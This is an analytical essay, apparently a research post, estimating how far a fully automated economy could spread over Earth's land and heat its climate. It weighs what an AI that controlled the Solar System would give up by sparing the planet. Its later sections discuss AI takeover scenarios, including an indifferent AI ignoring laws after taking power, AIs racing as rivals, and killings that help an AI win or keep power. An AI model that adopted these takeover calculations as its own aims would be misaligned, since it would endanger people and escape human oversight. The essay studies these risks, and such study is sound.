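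The land that farming and industry leave alone today is left over because it is bad for crops and cattle. Machines would rank land by sunlight, ore, cooling and distance from other machines, so today's leftover land is a poor guide to what they would leave alone. A hot desert, which ranks near the bottom for farming, would rank near the top for machines. A northern forest that gets little sun for half the year might rank low for both, unless it stood on something worth mining.

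### When better technology gives land back

Some farmland has also returned to nature, although the model seems to imply that progress always reduces wild land. The best historical evidence for land sparing is in Our World in Data's *Land Use* (2019), which reports that by 2014 farmers needed only 30% as much arable land as in 1961 to grow the same quantity of crops.

Doubling yields on all five plots, to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 0.4 tonnes, could shrink farming from three plots to one or expand it to four, depending on whether demand is limited. The original three plots produced 14 tonnes in total. If people want no more than that, the best plot can now supply everyone, so the price falls and farmers abandon the other two. If buyers will take any amount at $200 a tonne, the fourth plot now exceeds the 1.5-tonne margin, so farmers start using it too.

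The real world has been somewhere in between. According to FAO, the value of farm output per hectare rose by more than 60% between 2001 and 2023, from about $550 to almost $900, while total farmland shrank by 2%. Some of the extra output fed more people, and some went into products that people used to buy less of. The area under oil crops, for example, almost tripled between 1961 and 2014.

Pasture shrank by 150 million hectares while cropland grew by about 80 million, so the total area of farmland fell only slightly. Cropland contracted by 25 million hectares in Northern America and 13 million in eastern and southern Europe, but expanded by 75 million in Africa, 25 million in South America and 20 million in South-eastern Asia. The area under permanent crops such as cocoa, oil palm and coffee grew by more than 40%. An abandoned field in Europe is a poor replacement for tropical forest, even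 if the hectares cancel out in the total.

Land sparing works as well as it does because a person can eat only so much. Whether it would work for an AI economy depends on whether that economy would ever have enough electricity or computing power. The argument for using up the biosphere assumes it never would because its wants are unlimited, but that premise is disputed. If the economy did have enough, better solar panels would mean fewer solar farms. Otherwise, they would make it worth covering land that wasn't worth covering before.

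### Is the Earth a national park?

Some people who discuss AI risk draw a more hopeful lesson from parks. Humanity leaves some land to nature even where people could profit from using it. An AI that spread through the solar system could spare the entire Earth and still give up a smaller share of the planets than the share of land humanity gives up.

Protected areas cover 17% of the world's land, though many of them allow farming or other uses. The national park system of the United States, which is stricter than most, covers between 3% and 4% of the country. The Earth has about 0.22% of the combined mass of the eight planets. If an AI set aside the same share of that mass as the park system does of American land, it would spare about fifteen times the mass of the Earth.

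One objection is that mass is the wrong measure of how much an AI would give up by leaving the Earth alone, just as area is the wrong measure for parks. People have tended to put parks where land is cheap. *Three global conditions* reports that 24.4% of the land in large wild areas is protected, but only 5.8% of the land among cities and farms. To a young machine economy, the Earth would be more like city land than remote wilderness. Most of the planets' mass is in Jupiter and Saturn, where it is hard to get at, while the Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, is fairly close to the Sun, and has all the factories.

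People do sometimes turn down substantial sums of money to protect a view or a rare bird. Parks produce little partly because the law stops people from logging, mining and building in them, so low output doesn't prove that the land was worthless. Some American parks are close to big cities, where houses would sell very well. The shares in *Three global conditions* imply that slightly more than half of protected land lies in shared landscapes, among villages, ranches and working forests, rather than in wilderness.

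People forgo the gains from developing parkland because they want the view or the bird. Parks are therefore evidence about agents who care somewhat and have plenty to spare. They give some reason to think that an AI that cared slightly might leave the Earth alone if it had to give up little enough to do so. They give no reason to expect this of an indifferent AI, which wouldn't give up even 0.22% for something it didn't want. A closer comparison for that AI is how people have treated species they had no particular feelings about, which is much less reassuring.

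### Which reasons an indifferent AI would share

The three reasons for leaving land alone fit into one condition. Let F be the penalty that a user of the land can expect for breaking the law, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. Let V be the amount of profit that whoever controls the land would give up to keep it as it is. They will then use the land only if

p × y − c > F + V

For an indifferent AI that controls the land, V is zero by definition, regardless of how people feel about wild places or whether an AI could come to feel something similar.

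F depends on who holds power. It can restrain an indifferent AI while people still enforce the law, but after an AI takeover it is also zero unless some other powerful agent steps in. Even without a takeover, penalties have to rise with profits to remain a deterrent. A fine that deters a logging company might not deter a business that can earn a hundred times as much from the same valley, and the higher profit also gives the owner more reason to lobby to change the law.

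If F and V are both zero, land is protected only where using it is unprofitable. That is why most of today's lightly used land is left alone, so the counterargument is right that an indifferent AI wouldn't pave a mountain range at a loss. But parks near cities, wetlands that developers want and forests on good soil all depend on F and V, and they would be lost first. The remaining land would be whatever was least useful to machines, and it would shrink each time they got cheaper. The middle of Greenland has never needed a law to keep out wheat farming, but it would lose its protection once a mine there could turn a profit.

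## How far an automated economy could spread over the Earth

A shortage of people limits much of today's land use. A mining company can buy more excavators, but it can't increase the number of adults available to operate them, and a second factory is worthless if nobody is free to run it. An economy whose machines did all the work, including making more machines, wouldn't have this limit. It could spread within decades over land that has been unused for centuries.

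### How fast machines could build more machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in two ways how long an automated economy would take to double. One uses American manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its own buildings and equipment each year. If it made only more factories, it would take about two years to double. Better management by AI might shorten that.

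The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night at twice the usual human pace, it does $240,000 worth of manual labour a year and pays for itself in five months. But new robots need new factories, which lengthens the doubling time to a year or two, though savings on human engineers and managers might reduce it to a year or less. The final estimate is about a year in the main text and a more cautious "a few years" in the appendix.

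Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more detailed calculation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) He starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaces workers with robots and chips. He then uses John von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. He finds that physical output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Without fossil fuels, it takes closer to two years. These figures assume 2017 production methods and no new technology.

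The two results aren't independent, since Forethought credits Binder with suggesting the factory method. Both describe an economy that robots already run. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because power plants are expensive and the world starts with few robots.

Growth could then speed up. Forethought concludes from how costs fell in other industries as production rose that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. It bases its upper limit on how fast animals reproduce. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Flies show that something with a brain can copy itself that fast, but robots would also need microchips to be made for each copy.

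Many economists expect much slower growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years with others' claims of growth above 30% a year. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, model three scenarios up to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year, doubling every five years. These scenarios don't directly contradict Binder, because they measure GDP well before full automation and he measures physical output after it. But they suggest that the fast doublings would start later than his headline figure might suggest.

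Binder answers some of the usual objections. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He also argues that slow adoption would only delay the growth, and that if a state or country banned the robots, its neighbours would still get rich. The last reply is the weakest, because governments have kept some profitable technologies under control for decades, though few were as profitable as these robots would be.

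Factory capacity is a more concrete obstacle. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Current supplies of precision gears for the joints would cap output at around 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand took off at the end of 2027, they think 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. Their figures leave out robots that build robots, so they cover only the years before that feedback starts. In an interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, imagines a much faster transition, in which superintelligent systems convert car factories to robot production and create a robot economy within months.

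### The starting point

Today's machines take up very little room. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and consumed around 560 billion litres of water a year. That is well under a thousandth of the fresh water people withdraw, although a large data centre can still seriously strain the water supply of a dry town nearby.

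The world's data centres use an average of 47 gigawatts of electricity. If a data centre runs on solar power, most of the land it needs is for solar panels. Solar farms as productive as today's best could power all the world's data centres from about 5,000 square kilometres, or 0.003% of the Earth's land.

The agency expected demand to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, which is a doubling every five years. At that pace data centres would take more than forty years to use as much energy as the whole world economy does now, but at one doubling a year they would take less than nine.

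### Running out of land

Suppose solar farms yield 40 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. The world uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, so supplying all of it would take

20 × 10¹² W ÷ 40 W/m² = 5 × 10¹¹ m²

The panels would cover 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain, or 0.3% of the world's land including Antarctica. If energy use keeps doubling, they cover 43% of the land after seven doublings. More than half would still be open then, and the spread might not look like an emergency. After one more doubling the panels cover 86%, and the land runs out soon after.

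The figure of 40 watts per square metre is optimistic. Even if panels completely covered the ground and turned a fifth of the average sunlight into electricity, they would give 36. Bhadla Solar Park reaches about 40 watts per square metre in full sun, but only around 10 on average. At 10 watts per square metre, meeting today's energy use would take 1.3% of the land, and after six doublings it would take nearly all of it.

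Other corrections would leave more room for growth. Engines and power stations waste much of the 20 terawatts as heat, and an electric economy might do the same work with half as much. Better panels would also help, and floating panels could spread over the oceans, allowing almost two more doublings. None of these corrections changes the result much, because an input that is wrong by a factor of four shifts it by only two doublings.

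The time needed for eight doublings is less certain, because energy would lag behind robots. If all energy followed Binder's path for electricity, with a first doubling in four years and a second in two, and each later doubling also took two years, all eight would take 18 years from the start of the build-out. They would probably take longer in practice, because the last sites would be in the polar night or on mountainsides.

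Meeting people's own needs would require far less expansion than this. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take somewhat more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, solar panels producing 40 watts per square metre would cover 3.4% of the land. The remaining doublings of output would come from reinvestment. He expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with each other, so factories could replace the forest even if nobody wanted what they made.

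### Running out of cold

Reactors take up far less land than solar panels, but they add heat that the Earth's surface would not otherwise receive, because nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. Satellites that collect sunlight and beam it down would do the same. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect energy that would have warmed it anyway, although they are darker than most soil, and covering all the land with them might warm the planet by a degree or two.

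The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates the same amount back to space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If industry adds q watts per square metre, the planet has to warm until it radiates 240 + q. The average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvin (15°C). If the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects stays fixed, and the greenhouse effect keeps the surface warmer than the radiating layer by the same ratio as today, the new temperature is

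T = 288 K × (1 + q/240)^¼

Today's 20 terawatts, spread over 510 million square kilometres, come to only 0.04 watts per square metre. With all energy from sources other than sunlight at the ground, the doublings give:

| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | Added heat (W/m²) | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 15°C |
| 8 | 5,100 | 10 | 18°C |
| 10 | 20,500 | 40 | 26°C |
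| 12 | 82,000 | 161 | 54°C |
| 13 | 164,000 | 321 | 83°C |
| 14 | 328,000 | 643 | 126°C |

Eight doublings of energy use would warm the surface by three degrees, and the average surface temperature would pass the boiling point of water between the thirteenth and fourteenth doublings. Land for solar panels would therefore start to run out at about the same point as waste heat began to make the surface too hot, and switching from panels to reactors wouldn't delay these limits by much.

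The early rows understate the warming because they hold everything else fixed. Warmer air carries more water vapour, which traps more heat, and warmer poles have less ice to reflect sunlight. Climate scientists' usual central estimate is that about 3.7 extra watts per square metre eventually warm the surface by three degrees. Industry would release that much extra heat before the seventh doubling. The oceans would delay the warming because they take decades or longer to heat up, but at these rates of growth the delay would not help for long.

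Forethought also expects energy to be the binding limit on robots, but sets that limit rather high. In a note to its calculation, it says that the Earth would become uninhabitable if industry produced significantly more energy than the planet receives from the Sun. By the formula above, producing as much energy as the Earth receives would already bring the surface to over 90°C. Even the 5% that Forethought allots to robots would add almost 6°C if it came from reactors instead of solar panels.

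The physicist Tom Murphy calculated in 2011 that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in about 400 years. Energy use doubles every 30 years at that rate, so this would take thirteen or fourteen doublings, which agrees with the table. People generally take his result as a reason why growth can't go on for ever, but see the problem as too distant to worry about. With one-year doublings, the same growth would take thirteen or fourteen years.

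If the machines burned fossil fuels, carbon dioxide would do the damage much sooner. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by roughly 0.45 degrees, and people emit about 37 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels. If those emissions doubled three times, they would add a degree every seven or eight years. Binder thinks oil would run short after the economy had grown several-fold, but that coal and gas could last far longer, so a shortage of fuel wouldn't prevent this warming.

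These numbers support Christiano's view, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, that industrial by-products are a bigger threat than a Dyson swarm. Energy use would have to double about 44 times from today's level to match a swarm that captured most of the Sun's output, but an economy growing on the ground would seriously harm the climate after seven or eight doublings. An AI could still build a smaller structure that shaded the Earth.

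### A world that is 99% preserve

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes the opposite outcome with the same technology. The United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. People stay in charge until about then, when they hand control to AIs that they are fairly sure care about human interests. By 2036 the world has three kinds of territory. Heavy industry occupies special economic zones, with a vast strip mine beside a city-sized factory that has no people in it. Many people live in arcologies, tall buildings in open country that contain both homes and shops. Everything else, 99% of the world, is a historic or nature preserve.

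According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly friendly review, the governments' treaty confines AI-run industry to the zones and allows production of robots and computing power to grow no more than fourfold a year. Permits are so scarce in America that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. American output still grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling every 14 months. The reviewer thinks this is high and guesses 30 to 60%. Another sympathetic reader, in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, wishes the scenario explained its robot forecasts in more detail.

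Solar panels producing 40 watts per square metre on one per cent of the land could supply about 60 terawatts, three times what the world uses now. That might be enough for 2036. But according to a footnote to the scenario, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. If energy use grew as much, panels would need two-thirds of the land by the end of the decade. If reactors supplied the energy instead, their waste heat would warm the surface by more than two degrees, even without feedbacks. GDP can grow faster than energy use, but probably not by enough to keep energy use near 60 terawatts. The preserves therefore depend on the scenario's claim that the robot economy is moving most of its activity into space.

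### Who keeps the preserves, and who has to leave

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* asks how the scenario's world came to protect more than 90% of its land by 2036, when governments are struggling to protect 30% by 2030. The scenario doesn't say who campaigned for this or paid for it. People may drift away to the arcologies because the old places no longer offer them a living. Empty houses would then rot, and nature would take over the towns. Some would welcome that, but it would not preserve Paris as it was in 2025.

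Under the alternative, a negotiated plan, someone has to decide which neighbourhood becomes a warehouse and what happens to people who refuse to sell. In the scenario, landowners in the industrial zones receive huge sums, which satisfies those who want the money but not the hold-outs. According to the critique, a market would preserve the places where rich people live, and AI is unlikely to make the upkeep easy, because much of the knowledge of how to look after a place isn't in any database and some communities would refuse to share it with outsiders.

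In the discussion below the critique, one reader replies that inhabited regions are already like preserves, since zoning laws make them develop far more slowly than the industrial zones. This is probably the better reading of the 99%. It covers "everything else", including New York and San Francisco, which are supposed to look much as they did before. If the countryside also stays much the same, the preserve includes most of today's farms and has no more wild land than the world has now.

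The scenario also assumes land sparing, a point made in the critique. Industry run by robots would naturally concentrate in a few zones, because robots don't need schools nearby and factories work better close to their suppliers. The scenario leaves out land sharing, although many landscapes that conservationists value depend on grazing or small farms.

Farming is the harder case because it takes up far more land than buildings do. A commenter suggests moving it indoors, into stacked layers under lamps, if electricity and labour are cheap enough. Food for eight billion people supplies about one terawatt of energy. Lamps and plants together turn perhaps 1 to 2% of electricity into food energy, so growing all of it indoors would take 50 to 100 terawatts, several times the world's present energy use. Solar panels producing 40 watts per square metre could supply this from 1 to 2% of the land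 outside Antarctica, whereas crops now take 12% and pasture another 25%. Sparing this much land is physically possible, but the panels would use up the scenario's entire 1%, leaving none to power the factories.

The same commenter doubts that land would be scarce. They guess that AGI or an early superintelligence would need no more than 1% of the planet's surface, and probably between 0.0001% and 0.1%. This seems reasonable for an early system, since 1% of the land alone could supply three times today's energy use. But an industry that filled 1% of the land would need fewer than seven further doublings to fill the rest, so the guess is safe only if something stops the growth. The commenter says the guess holds at least until people can no longer overrule the AI.

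### Where the two pictures part

The growth rate mainly determines when the land runs out. Eight doublings take eight years at Binder's fastest pace and about forty at the 15% a year in Jones and colleagues' extreme scenario, and the land runs out in both cases if nothing intervenes. Slower growth helps because parliaments, courts and treaty negotiators don't speed up with the economy, and forty years would give them a chance to intervene.

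Which parts of the environment an automated economy damaged first would depend on its power source. Solar panels on the ground would cover deserts and grassland early but leave the climate roughly stable for a while. Reactors would leave the land open, but their waste heat would warm everything on it, including nature reserves.

Moving to space is the only one of these changes that removes the limit. If people held energy use on Earth at today's level while the whole economy doubled eight times, more than 99% of its energy use would have to be off Earth. But the factories that start the move have to come from Earth, and at each step it may be cheaper to build one more factory here. In AI 2040, governments overcome this by rationing growth on Earth.

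Governments might not stop the build-out. Binder argues that anyone who forbids it loses out to a neighbour who allows it, and that even people in full control of their machines could ruin the climate this way. An indifferent AI would have even less reason to stop, because machines tolerate heat much better than forests do. Industrial electronics can work in air at 50°C, so heat might not trouble the AI's equipment until around the twelfth doubling, when the average surface temperature would be 54°C. Most ecosystems would have collapsed several doublings earlier.

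## What it would cost an AI to leave the Earth alone

An AI that controlled the Solar System could avoid this damage by building its industry in space and letting sunlight through to the Earth. It would give up very little light. But keeping the planet livable would also slow the AI's growth, and an AI that could eventually reach other galaxies would lose far more from the delay than from giving up the light.

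### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches the Earth's orbit, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the Earth's distance from the Sun, 149.6 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, 6,371 kilometres. Its share of the light is therefore

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. This is still 174,000 terawatts, almost nine thousand times as much power as people use today.

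Leaving an Earth-sized hole in a Dyson swarm wouldn't be enough to protect the planet. Solar panels turn only part of the light into electricity and radiate the rest as heat, some of it towards the Earth. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* puts the warming at 140 degrees for a complete sphere large enough to keep its panels cool. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) proposes a partial sphere a little over twice as far from the Sun as the Earth is. It would capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than three degrees.

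An AI that used this design would give up 96% of the sunlight. It could probably give up much less, for example by shielding the Earth from the panels' heat, but it would have to give up at least the 4.5 parts in ten billion.

### Why Arnault keeps his $77

Yudkowsky uses the same fraction in his comparison with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault's $170 billion stands for the Sun's whole output, and $77 stands for the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Arnault wouldn't notice losing $77, but that isn't in itself a reason for him to give it away.

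Several readers replied that Arnault does give money away. He has supported the rebuilding of Notre-Dame and French food charities, and one reader put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. Another objected that Arnault can't give $77 to every stranger, since giving it to everyone alive would take more than three times his fortune. An AI's situation differs because there is only one Earth to spare.

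This is a fair objection to the analogy, but it doesn't explain why the AI would choose the Earth. Yudkowsky points out that if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. The AI would need some reason to pick the Earth, just as Arnault had some reason to support the causes he donated to.

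Yudkowsky later clarified that he was arguing only against the idea that the Solar System's size would keep the Earth safe. He agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", but says that whether he would depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on his fortune. If an AI did want people to live, it could keep them alive even in a small Solar System, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

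### The price of waiting

For an AI that could travel between galaxies, even the whole Sun would be a trivial sacrifice. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies, but that the expansion of space carries roughly three of them out of range every year. If a galaxy has a hundred billion stars, that is nearly ten thousand stars a second, so giving up the Sun would lose the AI as many stars as a delay of about a ten-thousandth of a second. The Sun would matter to such an AI mainly because it is nearby and could power the first launches.

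In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its eventual resources. Most of this gain would come from not having to keep the Earth livable. He thinks keeping it livable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year", but that someone who shares Soares's view of how abruptly AI will develop should expect a delay of only hours or days.

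Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually have.

Ord's numbers confirm the conversion from time to resources. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, or about a quarter of a galaxy. It would take five years to lose a billionth and less than two days to lose a trillionth. But the lengths of the delays are guesses. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and neither he nor Christiano offers an engineering plan.

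How much the AI gives up also depends on what it preserves. It gives up the least by uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running copies of their minds on computers. The table combines Greenblatt's guesses with Ord's rate of loss.

| What the AI preserves | Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| People as uploaded minds | About two days | 1 in a trillion |
| People in shelters | Probably under a month | Under 1 in 60 billion |
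| An intact Earth | Under three years, probably under one | Under 1 in 1.7 billion, probably under 1 in 5 billion |

An AI could keep people in shelters even if it went on to boil the oceans. It could build at full speed until it had enough factories to make the shelters, slow down while it moved everyone inside, and then speed up again. Neither shelters nor uploading people to computers would preserve the biosphere, and many people would regard uploading as a form of death, especially if nobody asked them first. To preserve the biosphere, the AI would have to keep the Earth intact and do more of its early building in space, where it has no factories yet.

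All these shares assume that the AI can leave the Solar System. If it couldn't, keeping the Earth intact would mean giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light for as long as the Sun shone. It would also mean giving up half the rock in the inner planets, which could be a serious loss.

An AI may also have less reason to hurry than the lost galaxies suggest. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. An AI might therefore wait for better spacecraft anyway. It would then lose very little by looking after the Earth in the meantime, as long as this didn't slow the design work.

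### How much caring is enough?

An AI that weighs costs against benefits will spare the Earth if it values an intact Earth more than whatever else it could have done with the resources. Let E be the value it places on an intact Earth, R the resources it could reach, c the share of them it would lose by sparing the Earth, and U(R) the value it gets from using R on everything else. It spares the Earth if

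E > U(R) − U((1 − c)R)

The right-hand side is the opportunity cost. For an indifferent AI, E is zero, so any gain at all is enough.

For any other AI, the answer depends on how much it values extra resources when it already has a lot. Suppose it can reach 20 billion galaxies and would lose 20 of them, a billionth of the total, by sparing the Earth.

An AI that left the Earth alone would lose 20 galaxies. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, it would strip the Earth unless it valued the planet more than 20 galaxies full of whatever else it wanted.

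Now suppose the AI has diminishing returns and gains one point each time its number of galaxies doubles. All 20 billion galaxies would give it about 34 points, and losing 20 of them would lower that total by 1.4 billionths of a point. It would spare the Earth even if it valued the planet at only a millionth of a point. If it could reach twice as many galaxies and still had to give up a billionth of them, it would lose the same number of points, whereas the proportional AI would lose twice as many.

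A reader on the forum LessWrong argued against Greenblatt that caring slightly about something is different from spending a slight share of your resources on it. Someone who gets a hundred times as much pleasure from peaches as from apples may buy only peaches, rather than fill 1% of the fruit bowl with apples. In the same way, an AI could have a mild preference for an intact Earth but want a galaxy more, even if that galaxy was only a billionth of what it could reach.

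Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to spend about a billionth to a trillionth of one's resources, however large the total. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare people. But he thinks human values often work differently, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

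The objection is right about an AI that values each additional unit of resources equally, because it could still do a great deal with a tiny share of an enormous total. The objection is weaker for an AI that values additional resources less as it gains more, or one that refuses to kill people whatever it would gain. The fact that leaving the Earth alone would take up only a billionth of an AI's resources doesn't show which kind of AI it would be.

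The same rule applies to the choice between an intact Earth and an alternative that takes fewer resources. If an AI cares only that people survive, it could keep them in shelters and use the rest of the planet. It would keep the forests only if it valued them, or people being able to live among them, more than the additional resources it would give up.

### Impatience

An AI that discounts the future loses far more from a delay than Ord's figures suggest. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a gain that arrives a month late loses

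1 − 1.05^(−1/12) ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4% of its value. If sparing the Earth pushes the AI's whole expansion back by a month, it loses 0.4% of everything it hoped to gain, which is four million times as much as a billionth. For the month to cost no more than a billionth, its discount rate would have to be below about 0.0000012% a year.

Impatience also changes which resources matter. Other galaxies are millions of years away even at the speed of light, so an AI with a 5% discount rate would place almost no value on them. It would value the resources it could use soon, and the Earth would be a large part of those.

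A patient AI would have much the same reason to hurry as an impatient one if it thought it had a 5% chance each year of losing everything to an enemy or an accident.

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI may value a takeover much less if it takes years, and would be more willing to accept a deal with people if it benefited immediately. It might therefore be less likely to seize the Earth, but more destructive if it did.

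### Rivals

Suppose two equally powerful AIs each double their industrial capacity every month. If one gets a two-day lead, it has

2^(2/30) ≈ 1.05

times the capacity of the other, or about 5% more. If they end up dividing the reachable universe in proportion to their capacity, the leader's share rises from 50% to about 51.2%, a gain of more than 200 million galaxies. But if both AIs waited two days, they would together lose only about a sixtieth of a galaxy.

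This is why Christiano treats speed as unimportant to a society of AIs but possibly crucial to each member. An AI that stopped for a month to protect the Earth would fall to half its rival's capacity and end up with a third of the universe instead of half. Both AIs might like the Earth and still destroy it, because each would lose part of its share if it alone slowed down.

A treaty between the two AIs could solve this problem. If both paused for a month, they would lose a quarter of a galaxy between them, so even a slight liking for the Earth could make the agreement worthwhile. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. AIs might be better at this than governments, for example if they could inspect each other's code, but nobody knows whether they could trust what they saw.

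Slower growth would weaken the pressure but not remove it. If capacity doubled every year, as Binder estimates for an automated economy, a two-day lead would mean about 0.4% more capacity and a month's lead about 6%. In his reply to Christiano under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources anyway, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believes.

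People are also rivals while an AI is still trying to take over. If sparing them raised its risk of defeat by one in a million, its expected loss would be a thousand times as large as if it gave up a billionth of its resources. Redwood Research therefore distinguishes deaths that are a by-product of industrial expansion, which an AI's slight concern for people might prevent, from killings that help an AI win or keep power, which such concern probably wouldn't prevent.

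### Priorities too small to act on

An AI could value the Earth enough to give up the resources needed to preserve it and still never act on that preference. A billionth of a $50,000 salary is five thousandths of a cent. Nobody makes plans around a preference worth that little, because even the time spent thinking about it would be worth more. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work.

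Christiano is more optimistic because he considers humanity as a whole. A trillionth of the world's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. Small priorities are easier to act on when the total is large, since a billionth of the world's resources, $100,000 a year, is enough to pay someone to work on one full time. For an AI that expected to reach 20 billion galaxies, planning would take a negligible share of its resources.

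The AI would have to protect the Earth while its industry was still young, when it might be making millions of decisions a day about where to build. If it gave protecting the Earth almost no weight, it could easily leave that priority out of those decisions before it had the resources of other galaxies.

Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely, partly because an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better than people at attending to small goals. He guesses that if an AI cares slightly about people, there is still roughly a 20% chance overall that it would fail to save them from industrial expansion, whether through impatience, rivalry or neglect.

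A weak reason to spare the Earth could therefore be enough for a patient AI with no rivals, provided it was willing to give up a small share of a very large total. But the small size of the loss is not itself a reason to spare the Earth.

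## Whether an AI would value nature or people for their own sake

Christiano thinks an AI could plausibly have a weak reason to spare the Earth, because most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on a wide range of causes. His examples under *But why would the AI kill us?* include the environment and treating fictional characters well.

In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he went further and said that people would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to helping weak creatures get what they want. A millionth of world output is about $100 million a year. People clearly spend more than that, since a single American animal charity, the ASPCA, raises over $300 million a year.

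Christiano calls this kindness, in a narrower sense than the everyday one. He counts an agent as kind if it gives some weight to what existing weak agents want, and he measures its kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping them get it. Being kind to cows means caring whether the actual cows get what they want, which is different from liking the look of cows in a field.

This definition covers people well and many animals reasonably well, but it doesn't cover forests, because a forest doesn't want anything. A kind AI would have reason to keep a forest only for the sake of the animals that live there or the people who would miss it.

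### Why a messy mind might care a little

Christiano reads Soares and Yudkowsky as saying there is a 90% chance that an AI's kindness would be below one part in a trillion, which would make it at least a million times less kind than people. He finds that confidence strange, because the only intelligent species anyone has observed turned out kinder than that.

His main argument is that minds form preferences messily, so they have many chances to pick up a bit of kindness. Suppose a mind ends up with n independent preferences, and each has a chance p of including some kindness. The chance that at least one of them does is

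1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a thousand preferences and a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, this comes to 63%. I made these inputs up, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the thousand preferences all came from ten independent sources, the chance would be only 1%. Christiano claims that real minds are closer to the first case. He adds that training would hardly ever remove such a small amount of kindness, because the kindness would barely affect the AI's performance.

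Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from a series of evolutionary accidents. Early humans lived among allies and had to trade favours, but they weren't clever enough to track exactly who was related to whom or who owed what. They understood other people partly by imagining themselves in their place. Religion and a belief in objective morality also contributed, and evolution had little time to remove the kindness once people became clever. He thinks other evolved species might occasionally be kind, but that an AI almost certainly wouldn't be. Christiano takes Yudkowsky's odds of kindness to be perhaps 5% for aliens and roughly zero for AI.

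Christiano argues that this list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten unrelated accidents each made people a bit kinder, other minds would have accidents of their own, and some of those would probably make them kinder too. It would also be surprising if humans were an extreme case, because ten unrelated accidents would very rarely all push toward kindness.

AI training also has possible sources of kindness that evolution lacked. Developers reward AI systems for behavior that people like, and the systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it by or about people who care for others. Natural selection shaped animals that had no concept of reproductive fitness, whereas a language model has a detailed concept of kindness before anyone tries to make it kind.

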